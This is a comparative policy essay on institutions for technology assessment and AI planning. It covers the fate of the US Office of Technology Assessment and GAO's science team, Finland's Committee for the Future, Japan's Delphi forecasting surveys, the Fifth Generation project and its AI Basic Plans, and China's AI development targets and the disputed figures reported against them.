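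Packard had predicted that other bodies would take over any essential work. Congress turned to the National Academies at first, and its requests for studies rose from about 22 in a typical two-year Congress to 59 in 1997 and 1998, but by 2001 and 2002 they had fallen back to the old level. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service moved most of its science specialists into its other policy divisions. Its managers thought this improved its work, but Peter Blair, who wrote a book on the office, thought it weakened coverage of science policy. The auditors carried out their first assessment in 2002, on biometrics at the border. Other bodies were available to do the office's work, but for several years none did much of it, perhaps because they were unsuited to it or because Congress did not want it very much.

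### The 2019 review and the auditors' science team

In 2018 Congress ordered an outside review of whether it needed a separate source of scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) found that part of the problem was that committees lacked the time and staff to use the advice they received, so more reports alone would not solve it. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and committees held far fewer hearings than they had around 1980. The panel wanted the auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do more assessments and the Congressional Research Service to answer technical questions faster. It also proposed a small new office to help committees hire scientists and watch for emerging issues.

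The panel did not evaluate reviving the old office, on the grounds that Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO instead. Panel member Michael McCord told the House science committee that reviving it would not be a terrible idea, but he doubted that Congress would sustain something it had declined to do for 25 years. Critics at two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, questioned whether an organisation of auditors could adapt to work that involves values and guesses about the future. In *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment*, Schuman and Graves (2019) also wanted more analysis of what reviving the office would require.

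GAO had already created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. The team grew from 49 people to 94, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*. It also offers policy options, and its two-page briefs on new technologies partly answer the old complaint that technology assessments were slow. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* called the team the closest Congress had come to reviving OTA. But GAO published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

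The team depends on the budget of GAO, which has political enemies for reasons unrelated to the team's work. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to cut GAO's funding by 49% (Roll Call, *House appropriators approve legislative branch bill with GAO cuts*, 2025). The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats attributed the cut to GAO's findings that the administration was illegally withholding money. GAO's head warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress, which the agency had provided more than 1,100 times in 2024.

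That cut did not become law. In May 2026 the committee approved a smaller cut of 25%, to $611.9 million, which implies that GAO's budget had stayed at roughly $816 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists no House or Senate floor vote on the bill as of the end of July.

### Attempts at revival

Because the 1972 Act is still law, Congress could in principle reopen the office by funding it. Members tried several times to add $2.5 million for it to spending bills, and in 2016 the House rejected one attempt by 179 votes to 223. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final act left the money out. Since 2019, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has introduced bills to rename the office and change how it works.

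The latest bill, H.R. 10946, dates from October 29, 2026, and has one Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes provisions that respond fairly directly to the old criticisms. Individual members could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days. The board would have to balance formal assessments between the parties as far as practicable, and the director would publish each year how many of each party's requests the office had completed. But the bill specifies no funding, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* noted that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers that November. Takano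 could therefore reintroduce the bill in a House that his party controls.

AI is now the main argument for reviving the OTA. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff who know only that their boss "wants to do something on AI", and who get much of their information from company briefings. The complaint in the 1960s was similar, but it concerned reliance on government scientists. A revived office could explain the options to members and question what companies tell them. It could not test AI models itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, unless Congress also lifted the 1972 Act's ban on running laboratories or test facilities.

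### Finland's Committee for the Future

In the early 1990s Finland went through a severe recession in which output fell by about a tenth, trade with the Soviet Union collapsed, and unemployment rose from around 3% to more than 15%. Parliament asked the government for a report on the country's long-term prospects, and in 1993 it appointed a temporary committee to consider the report. It made the committee permanent in 2000. Like the American commissions whose proposals governments adopt most often, the committee was created after a crisis, but its task was to discuss the future rather than explain what had gone wrong.

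Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament, divided among the parties roughly in proportion to their seats in the chamber. Its counterpart in the government is the prime minister, and it seldom handles legislation, according to its *Committee reports 2015–2018* (2018). At least once in each parliamentary term, the government must send parliament a report on the long-term future that includes its objectives and targets. The committee drafts parliament's reply, and the full chamber votes on it. This process makes governments and oppositions write down what they want for the country and answer each other in public. But a government does not have to fund the goals in its report, and the next government writes a new one.

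The committee also comments on proposals from elsewhere, such as the European Commission's 2020 foresight report, and commissions studies. The best known are its surveys of radical technologies.

### How the technology surveys work

The committee began developing its survey method, the Radical Technology Inquirer, in 2012. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2014) contains the first edition, which appeared in Finnish a year before the English version. Later editions cover 2018 to 2037 and 2026 to 2045.

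Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues explain in *Radical Technology Inquirer* that their method, unlike a Delphi survey, starts from a systematic collection of scientific and technological news. The researchers use this news to pick 100 technologies that might matter within 20 years. They also divide society into 20 "value-producing networks", each built around a need such as passenger transport, health care or acquiring information. For each network they describe the dominant way of meeting the need and a possible challenger. They then assess how mature each technology is and score its likely impact on every network, 2,000 pairs in all. Members of the public and interested groups contribute through continuous crowdsourcing and evaluation.

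This design can reveal effects that a study of one industry would miss. A technology that matters a little in fifteen networks may be more important than one that transforms a single network. But the total scores depend on which networks and scoring rules the researchers choose. Splitting transport into two networks and merging two others could change the ranking without any new evidence.

In 2016 the committee published its first check on the survey, a preliminary investigation of how the technologies had developed since 2013. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, a list of the committee's publications, includes it. The researchers also updated the list of 100 technologies that year. Three years is too short to test a forecast of social change over two decades. Such a check can show whether a laboratory technology has advanced, but not whether it has changed how people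 travel or learn. The periods the surveys cover have not ended yet, and a score for maturity or impact is harder to judge right or wrong than a probability with a date attached.

Besides forecasts, the 2018 edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2019), set out 100 legislative objectives for easing the adoption of the technologies, as well as 100 new professions. The committee introduced it as "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies", a strong claim given that most of the developments it listed had not happened yet. The legislative objectives are the easiest part to evaluate, because someone could count how many parliament has enacted, as Tama did for American commissions. Such a count would be more useful evidence of the committee's influence than another edition of the survey.

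### The 2026 survey and AI

Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to carry out much of the process for the latest edition, *Societal transformations 2026*. They wanted to update the picture of the 100 technologies and to test how far AI could support a complete survey under explicit rules. The appendices run to more than 2,000 pages and contain the sources, maturity assessments and impact scores. They were designed mainly for AI systems to read, and one of the researchers built a chatbot that answers questions from the material. The researchers warn that the quality of the answers varies with the model, even when the data and instructions are identical.

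The chatbot makes a large body of evidence usable for a member of parliament with a specific question and ten minutes to spare. It also makes the committee more dependent on a technology whose effects the committee is trying to judge. If the model misreads a source, the error could affect the scores and reappear in the chatbot's explanation of them, and few members will look through 2,000 pages to find it. Others can check for errors because the sources are published. The American office dealt with the same problem by having outside experts review each report, which was slow but did not require readers to do the checking.

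The clearest evidence of the committee's influence comes from outside Finland. In 2016 the European Commission invited bids for a project to extend the survey method to the European level, and the Finnish Futures Research Centre led the group that carried it out, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *The Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer*. In 2021 the committee applied the method to the United Nations' development goals, and in 2022 it published a report on a world summit of parliamentary committees for the future. These examples show that other institutions found the method and the idea of such a committee worth copying, but not that a Finnish law or budget changed.

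### Neutral options or recommended goals

The Office of Technology Assessment analysed policy without setting goals, and it lost its funding in 1995. Finland's Committee for the Future debates goals, though it has no budget to carry them out, and it has lasted more than thirty years. This comparison does not show that neutrality is a weakness. The Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created two years after the technology office, also analyses policy without recommending any, and it kept its funding in 1995. The bodies that American presidents appointed in the 1960s to work on national goals disappeared faster than the technology office did. The Finnish committee may have survived because of its origins in a national crisis more than because of its method.

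Politicians' personal stake in each body seems a better explanation for why the Finnish committee survived and the technology office closed. The Finnish committee consists of serving politicians from government and opposition, who would lose their own seats on it if they abolished it. The technology office had a separate staff and a visible line in the budget, and only a dozen members of Congress sat on its board, so when a new majority wanted savings, few of its members had anything to lose by closing it. The political systems also differ. Finnish governments are usually coalitions, and parties that expect to govern together later have a reason to keep a shared forum. In Washington, the party that took over the House in 1995 had been in the minority there for forty years.

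How long these bodies lasted doesn't show how much influence they had. In 23 years, the Office of Technology Assessment contributed to at least one law and to many debates. For the Finnish committee, it is easier to show that people take part than that policy changes. However, the Finnish procedure produces a government's written objectives and a parliamentary reply that includes the opposition's views, which the American office never tried to produce. These documents are the beginnings of a shared objective, although nobody is required to fund it.

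A parliament dealing with transformative AI could want both kinds of advice. Members might ask neutral analysts whether a company's safety claim holds up, and debate among themselves how much unemployment the country should accept in return for faster growth. The missile defence dispute suggests that the two jobs should be separate, because analysts who appear to be choosing the goal lose the trust of people who want a different one. Separation would not fully protect the analysts, though. Republicans accused GAO of liberal bias in 2025 although its main work is auditing, and the technology office lost its funding even though the man cutting it praised its staff.

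## Japan's expert surveys and the Fifth Generation computer project

About every five years since 1971, Japan's government has surveyed large groups of scientists and other experts on when they expect particular developments to arrive. Finland's technology surveys instead score technologies from published news. In 1982 Japan also began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, on the advice of a committee with firm views about how such a computer should work. Japan has had an AI law since 2025 and, under that law, a national AI plan that the government intends to revise every year.

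### How a Delphi survey works

Japan's surveys use the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the air force. It collects a group's judgment without a meeting, because in a meeting a senior or forceful member can sway the rest.

Suppose the organisers want to know when a machine will interpret a phone call between Japanese and English speakers as well as a professional interpreter does. They ask five experts, who answer separately. The experts and dates below are invented.

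| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2030 | 2033 |
| Expert B | 2032 | 2034 |
| Expert C | 2035 | 2036 |
| Expert D | 2040 | 2038 |
| Expert E | 2055 | 2055 |
| Median | 2035 | 2036 |
| Lower and upper quartile | 2032 and 2040 | 2034 and 2038 |

After the first round the organisers put the five dates in order. The median is the middle date, 2035, and the quartiles are the second and fourth, 2032 and 2040, with the middle half of the answers between them. Each expert sees these three dates, but not who gave which answer, and then answers again. A reconsiders how long companies take to turn a prototype into a product and moves three years later. D moves two years earlier. E still thinks the machines will fail on noisy lines and regional accents for decades, and doesn't move. The median is now 2036, and the gap between the quartiles has shrunk from eight years to four.

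One extreme answer cannot distort the median, which would be 2036 even if E had said 2155. But E also has almost no influence on the result if she is right. The narrower gap means the experts agree more, perhaps because they thought harder or because they disliked standing apart from the group.

In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba examined how repeating a Japanese survey changed the answers. Opinions converged, especially on timing. The expected date moved two or three years later for around 20% of topics, and the spread of answers narrowed for about half. They measured agreement, so their results cannot show whether the second answers were more accurate than the first.

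### Fifty years of national surveys

The Science and Technology Agency began the surveys, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the science ministry, now runs them. Panels of specialists write the topics, each describing a possible development. For each one, experts say how important it is, how Japan compares with other countries, when it will happen and what Japan should do first to bring it about.

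The agency sent more than 1,000 topics to about 3,000 experts for the fifth survey, published in 1992 (NISTEP, 1994). For the eighth, more than 170 specialists in 13 panels chose 858 topics, and 2,300 people responded. *Overview of technology foresight in Japan* reports 932 topics and 4,309 respondents for the tenth survey, in 2014. About 5,300 experts took part in 2019, according to NISTEP (2024). NISTEP sent out the twelfth survey in June 2024, with roughly 840 topics extending to 2055. One of its eight fields covers AI and information technology. Only people who answer the first questionnaire receive the second.

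The early surveys used only Delphi forecasts. From the seventh survey onwards, the organisers added other methods, including scenarios. For the ninth, NISTEP replaced panels for separate disciplines with mixed ones and asked them to consider "what we should do from now onward" to solve national and global problems. In the eleventh, participants also described the society they wanted. So a forecasting body gradually took on part of the work of choosing goals. Experts who predict when a technology will arrive now also help decide which technologies to ask about, and may themselves work on one of those technologies.

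The results are meant to inform the Science and Technology Basic Plans, five-year plans for government research policy that Japan has adopted since 1996. *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (Kondo and Hiromatsu, 1997) described the survey as a basic tool for planning research policy. Cuhls (2016), a German specialist in foresight, writes that a 2001 reorganisation of science policy allowed a closer link with the council that advises the Cabinet on science. The government also drew on the results for "Innovation 25", a long-term strategy. Cuhls also asks whether the surveys are worth the huge effort, and thinks that combining their methods and databases could let them answer questions about society and feed the answers into policy.

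This evidence shows that officials had the survey results at certain times, but not that the results changed a budget. A ministry can probably find support among 800 topics for most of what it already wants. The surveys continued after the ruling party lost power in 1993 and again in 2009, perhaps partly because they cost little and commit no government to anything.

### How many topics came true

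Japanese researchers have checked whether the developments described in the old survey topics happened. The table, from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), shows how expert panels judged the topics of the first five surveys about 20 years after each one.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
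| First (1970–71) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

About 70% of the topics came true counting partial successes, and between 10% and 28% without them. The higher figure is rather generous, because the panels counted a topic as partly realised if only some of its content had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others.

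The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. The experts may have become worse at forecasting, but they may also have chosen more ambitious topics, or the judges may have been stricter, since different people assessed the first survey in 1989 and the fifth some twenty years later. If partly realised topics also count, the share was slightly higher for the fifth survey (68%) than for the first (64%).

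The rate does not measure timing. If experts in 1971 expected something by 1980 and it arrived in 1988, it still counts as realised in the 1989 check. Forecasters who attach a probability and a deadline to each event face a stricter test. The rate also leaves out everything the panels didn't think to ask about. Missing a technology that changed the economy would not lower the rate, although for a government that would be a worse failure than getting a date wrong.

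An average across all subjects is also a poor guide to AI, because forecasts about computing may be much better or worse than forecasts about medicine or transport. The Institute for Future Engineering addressed this in a later study for NISTEP, which covered topics from the surveys of the 1990s. Such checks are meant partly to compare fields and find out why some topics failed. The researchers also made the procedure stricter by looking for published evidence that a topic had come true. Where they could not judge a topic objectively, they surveyed experts.

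### The committee that chose a computer

The surveys covered hundreds of topics. In 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which was responsible for industrial policy, focused on one when it asked a committee what kind of computer should come next. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee. The engineer Hajime Karatsu led a subcommittee on what society would need from computers. Hideo Aiso of Keio University led another on the design of the machines, and Kazuhiro Fuchi, from a government laboratory, led one on theory.

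Computers had by then passed through four generations, from vacuum tubes to chips with many thousands of transistors. The committee thought the fifth would differ in function as well as hardware. It would work with knowledge, and people would be able to talk to it in ordinary language. The committee presented its conclusions to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981.

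The committee's forecast concerned the method. *Aim of the Project*, by ICOT, the institute that later ran the project, describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future information processing. ICOT therefore chose logic programming as the basis for the whole system. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, whereas in most programming languages she writes out the steps the computer must take. Given that Hanako is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yui's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Hanako is Yui's grandmother.

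A system with a million such facts would need a great deal of computing power, and the planners expected to get it from parallel machines, in which many processors work at the same time. Logic seemed well suited to this because different processors can follow different rules at once. The goal was to combine logic and parallel processing in a working prototype within about ten years.

MITI thus received a forecast and a goal from the same people. The forecast that inference was the future of computing made an inference machine the obvious thing to build, but if the forecast was wrong, the project could succeed technically and still have no influence on later computing.

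### What the project built

In 1982 the government and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project, with Fuchi as its research director. The big electronics companies lent it engineers, and several, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, built versions of the machine. The government paid for the research. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Other accounts give a similar sum in yen but only about $320 million, because the yen rose sharply during the project and they convert at a lower value for the yen.

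The Fifth Generation project's budget was small for a national programme. Annual spending was below 1% of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research, according to the encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*. Foreign governments and companies still reacted with alarm, because Japanese firms had recently taken large shares of the markets for cars and memory chips. American computer companies formed a joint research consortium, and the US Defense Department started a large programme on AI and advanced computing. Britain began its own programme, and the computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens opened a shared research centre in Munich. The announcement of the goal probably had more effect abroad than anything the project later built.

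ICOT worked in three stages and completed its prototype by 1992. It consisted of parallel inference machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a logic-based programming language. Researchers tried the system on problems such as legal reasoning, chip design and protein sequence comparison. Follow-up work continued for a few more years, partly to move the software to ordinary computers.

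By then few customers wanted such a machine. Intel and other chip makers had a mass market to pay for faster general-purpose processors and released new models every year or two, so a special-purpose computer that took years to design could lose its advantage before anyone sold it. Companies had also grown disappointed with expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from a specialist's knowledge, because the rules were expensive to collect and failed in unfamiliar cases. Buyers were spending their money on personal computers and networks instead. The approach that eventually succeeded in AI was the neural network, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to fit its training data instead of following written rules. Parallel hardware proved essential for neural networks, as the committee had forecast for AI, but the committee had chosen a different kind of program.

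### Failure or success

Critics call the project a failure because it led to no successful product. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that industrial competitiveness was never its goal, and that the government was funding basic research that would benefit the international community. Consistent with this, ICOT published its work, gave its software away and hosted foreign visitors.

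This defence is fair for the prototype, but it goes too far. The industry ministry had backed the project, and the committee had presented its design as the next generation of computers in general, so it is reasonable to judge the forecast by what computers became. By that test the project failed, even though ICOT met its own technical goal.

Foreign specialists who evaluated the work in 1992 had more access to it than most critics. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism. The American computer scientist Evan Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, offered what he called an "insider's view", having spent a year at the institute on a grant for visiting researchers. Because both men worked in fields close to ICOT's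 own, they were well placed to judge the quality of the research but less likely to question the choice of logic.

The claim that the project trained people is plausible but hard to test. About a hundred young engineers worked on parallel computing for part of their careers, when few places in Japan offered it, and most went back to companies or universities. But nobody can know what they would have done otherwise. Any benefit from the training also has to be weighed against a decade of work on an approach that the market did not adopt.

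The Japanese government might have noticed the mistake earlier. The project's three stages gave the government two natural points to stop or change direction, and by the late 1980s it was clear that ordinary processors were improving fast. ICOT changed many technical details but kept logic programming at the centre, because it defined the project. MITI's next large computing programme, in the 1990s, included neural networks.

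### The AI law and the headquarters

Japan's current AI policy is based on a law, unlike the Fifth Generation project. Parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology in May 2025. The governing coalition lacked a majority in the lower house at the time, so it needed opposition votes. In its outline of the bill, the government listed as principles that Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself, strengthen its AI industry, and ensure that people develop and use AI openly and properly.

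The law provides for a headquarters, which the government set up on September 1, 2025. The prime minister leads it, and every Cabinet minister is a member (The Japan Times reported its first meeting, under Shigeru Ishiba). The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet then adopts. An expert panel only advises. The headquarters is closer to a statutory interagency task force than to a commission, and its members control the ministries that must carry out the plan.

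The Cabinet adopted its first plan on December 23, 2025, under Sanae Takaichi, who had succeeded Ishiba. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" through "Trustworthy AI". The government hopes AI will help with a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It admits that Japan has fallen behind even some smaller economies in AI investment and development.

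*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) followed on July 14, 2026. It keeps the first plan's aim and adds a response to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The government now wants organisations to redesign their work around AI. It emphasises AI for particular industries and for robots and vehicles, where it thinks Japan's factories and workplaces can supply data that others lack. It also wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company.

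### Targets that disappeared

A draft of the first plan was much more specific. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) reported in December that the government intended to raise the share of people using generative AI from about 25% in fiscal 2024 to 50%, and eventually to 80%, and to attract ¥1 trillion of private investment. The plan that the Cabinet adopted later that month replaced both targets with a promise to "set appropriate benchmarks". The second plan repeated the same sentence seven months later.

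The usage targets had drawbacks, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month would presumably count towards the 80%, and a government cannot make people use a product. But a poor target that people can check may be more useful than none, because an opposition party or a journalist can ask why progress is slow. The firmest commitment in the first plan was to immediately increase the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, to about twice its size. *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (Adnkronos, 2025) reported that Takaichi also told the headquarters that the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI-related measures.

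### Whether the forecasts shaped the plan

The Cabinet does not mention NISTEP's surveys in either plan, although the twelfth survey covered AI and its questionnaires went out 18 months before the first plan. The forecasts it cites are economic. In the second plan, it cites a projection by two government economic councils that faster AI adoption will raise productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points. In its presentation slides, the Cabinet Office (2026) cites an estimate by the Mizuho financial group that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers.

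These estimates concern what Japan might gain if AI spreads, and have little to do with when AI will be able to do a given task. Officials could still be using the surveys indirectly, because the AI plan has to fit with the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, which the surveys are supposed to inform. A direct link is unlikely, though, because the surveys run on a five-year cycle and the AI plan is revised every year. NISTEP held both rounds of the twelfth survey in the summer of 2024, and one of its researchers presented an overview at a conference in November 2025 (Kuroki, 2025). In July 2026 the Cabinet wrote that the situation in AI had changed significantly in only six months. The current surveys cannot keep up with that, but a short Delphi survey on a few dozen AI questions, repeated before each annual revision, probably could.

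### The four questions

The Fifth Generation project's technical goal was specific enough to check, and ICOT delivered the prototype. Japan's goal of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world" is too vague to check unless the headquarters publishes the benchmarks it has promised twice.

The Fifth Generation goal was widely accepted, but commitment to it was limited. Companies lent their engineers but did not build their businesses on the result. The whole Cabinet backs the AI plan, and legislators outside the government voted for the law. Businesses want more say in the details. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the second plan's draft, as it had with earlier AI guidelines, and asked for about a month.

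Neither goal has been through a change of ruling party. The Fifth Generation project continued under several prime ministers, all from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and the AI plan has passed from one LDP prime minister to another. Annual revision makes it easy for a new government to keep the plan's name and change its contents.

The project depended mainly on funding, which ran out when the ministry turned to other research. The AI plan has both funding and a statute, but the law mostly has the government encourage companies to act voluntarily. The government can spend on data centres, research and its own use of AI, and it has already given its AI tool to 180,000 public employees. It has much less power to make a private company adopt AI or to stop one from developing a dangerous model.

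## China's AI plans and their dated targets

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, includes numerical targets in its AI plans, whereas Japan's Cabinet removed the numbers from its plan before adopting it in December 2025. In 2017 the State Council published targets for the AI industry through 2030. Officials in ministries and provinces use such targets to learn what the leadership wants, but the targets are less useful as a record of what happened afterwards.

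### From an academicians' study to a national plan

China had a national AI policy before 2017. In May 2016 the government issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (title as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The plan was part of "Internet+", a campaign to spread internet services through older industries, and officials mainly wanted AI to support new businesses.

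Senior scientists had a broader ambition, which Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former executive vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, set out in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). After reviewing sixty years of AI research, he argued that the field was entering a new stage. He named five areas of research: big-data intelligence, in which machines draw knowledge from very large collections of data; crowd intelligence, in which many people or machines work on a problem over a network; cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images and sound; hybrid intelligence, which joins people and machines in one system; and autonomous systems, which include self-driving vehicles.

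The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The plan lists the five areas Pan had forecast, nearly unchanged, as the fields in which China should make important progress by 2020, according to DigiChina's full translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The State Council also announced an advisory committee on AI strategy, and an author note on the website of the bookseller Schweitzer lists Pan as the committee's director.

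Japan's Fifth Generation planners also combined the two roles, but they staked their project on logic programming. The Chinese government spread its support across five areas and told officials to respect companies' own technical choices, so one wrong forecast would do less damage.

### The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council set its targets in three steps.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
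|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Standing in the world | In step with advanced countries | Some technologies lead the world | The world's primary AI innovation centre |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of AI laws and security assessment | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

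Roughly, the core industry consists of companies that make AI, and the related industries are those whose growth AI is supposed to drive. To meet the targets exactly, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and then by 20% a year. Related industries would have to grow fivefold over the first period and then double.

Foreigners paid most attention to China's 2030 goal of becoming the primary innovation centre, which American officials have often cited as a reason for the United States to act. It is also the hardest goal to check, because the State Council did not say how to measure it.

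### How ministries, provinces and companies responded

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up an office to carry out the plan. The State Council told it to organise research as "1+N", meaning one large new programme on basic theory and shared technologies, plus the many existing state programmes on subjects such as chips and supercomputers. Officials were to assess progress every year and at a midpoint.

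In December 2017 the industry ministry turned the broad goals into a three-year plan with its own measures, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). For example, it wanted face recognition systems to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes. Unlike "world-leading", that target can be tested in a laboratory. The science ministry had meanwhile picked companies to lead particular fields: Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

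*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces much of the plan's funding to a system of state venture capital funds that began in 2005. Governments had been creating an average of 238 such funds a year, and the plan redirected them towards AI. Private investors clustered on the coast, but state funds were spread more widely and could pay for AI projects in inland provinces that those investors ignored. Provinces and cities also wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies.

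### What the trillion yuan measures

In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced that China's core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). That is three times the 2025 target and also exceeds the 2030 target. Some of the excess is probably real growth from the generative AI boom, which the planners could not have known about in 2017, but some may come from changes in what officials count.

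That August, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under Li's ministry, gave the same 1.2 trillion yuan as the size of the "AI industry", without the word "core". CAICT attributed 55% of the industry to applications, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). If the 2017 planners meant mainly chips, models and basic software by "core", the comparable figure would be about 540 billion yuan, enough to meet the 2025 target but only about half of the 2030 target.

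The cities' figures also conflict. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, or half the national total, which implies a total of about 700 billion. CAICT's growth rate of 40% implies a total of about 860 billion for that year. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 550 billion for 2025 after growth of more than 30%, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. Beijing and Shanghai together would then have exceeded the national total implied by Beijing's figures.

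Different definitions could explain this without anybody lying. A city can count a camera maker or a car company as an AI company, and its officials have a reason to do so if their superiors judge them by the total. Some scepticism is still fair. The governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, admitted in January 2017 that officials there had inflated fiscal figures for years, and the province now aims for an AI industry of 100 billion yuan by 2027.

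Size is also a poor guide to whether China leads in the technology. Singer and Sheehan write that ChatGPT showed in late 2022 that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones, despite years of heavy investment. China's position has improved a great deal since then, but the number of models it has released still overstates it. By July 2025 Chinese organisations had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40%, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). In March 2026 they accounted for seven of the 28 highest-rated language models, or 25%, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

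### Every province builds the same thing

If every province wants to show support for the national goal, many will build the same things. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the result in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the local grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the computing power. Many state companies and agencies also keep their own servers instead of renting from large cloud providers. China's scarce AI chips are therefore scattered among small installations that use them inefficiently.

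Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping himself complaining at a July 2025 meeting that new projects were "always the same few things": AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing them. The data centres are a fair example of what the businessman Philip Sporn feared in 1966 from official national goals, although Chinese officials face pressures that American ones did not.

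Duplication is partly useful because rival provinces try different approaches and some succeed. Chinese leaders regard this as a proven way to spread a technology, since many internet projects of the 2010s failed but the survivors changed the economy. The method works less well when the provinces all buy the same scarce chips.

### AI Plus and its 90%

Party leaders launched "AI Plus", modelled on Internet+, at their annual economic conference in December 2024. The following July, Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a signal that helped officials and companies find resources for AI but did not assign tasks to ministries. On August 21, 2025, about five weeks after Xi's complaint, the State Council added some of the missing detail in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025).

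The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning ministry, coordinates the work.

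The State Council did not specify what the percentages refer to. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, household appliances and watches. If officials count people who own at least one, China could pass 90% largely because people replace their old phones. If they count businesses that use AI agents for real work, reaching 90% by 2030 would be extraordinary. Plans for single sectors can be easier to check. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, for instance, includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark companies.

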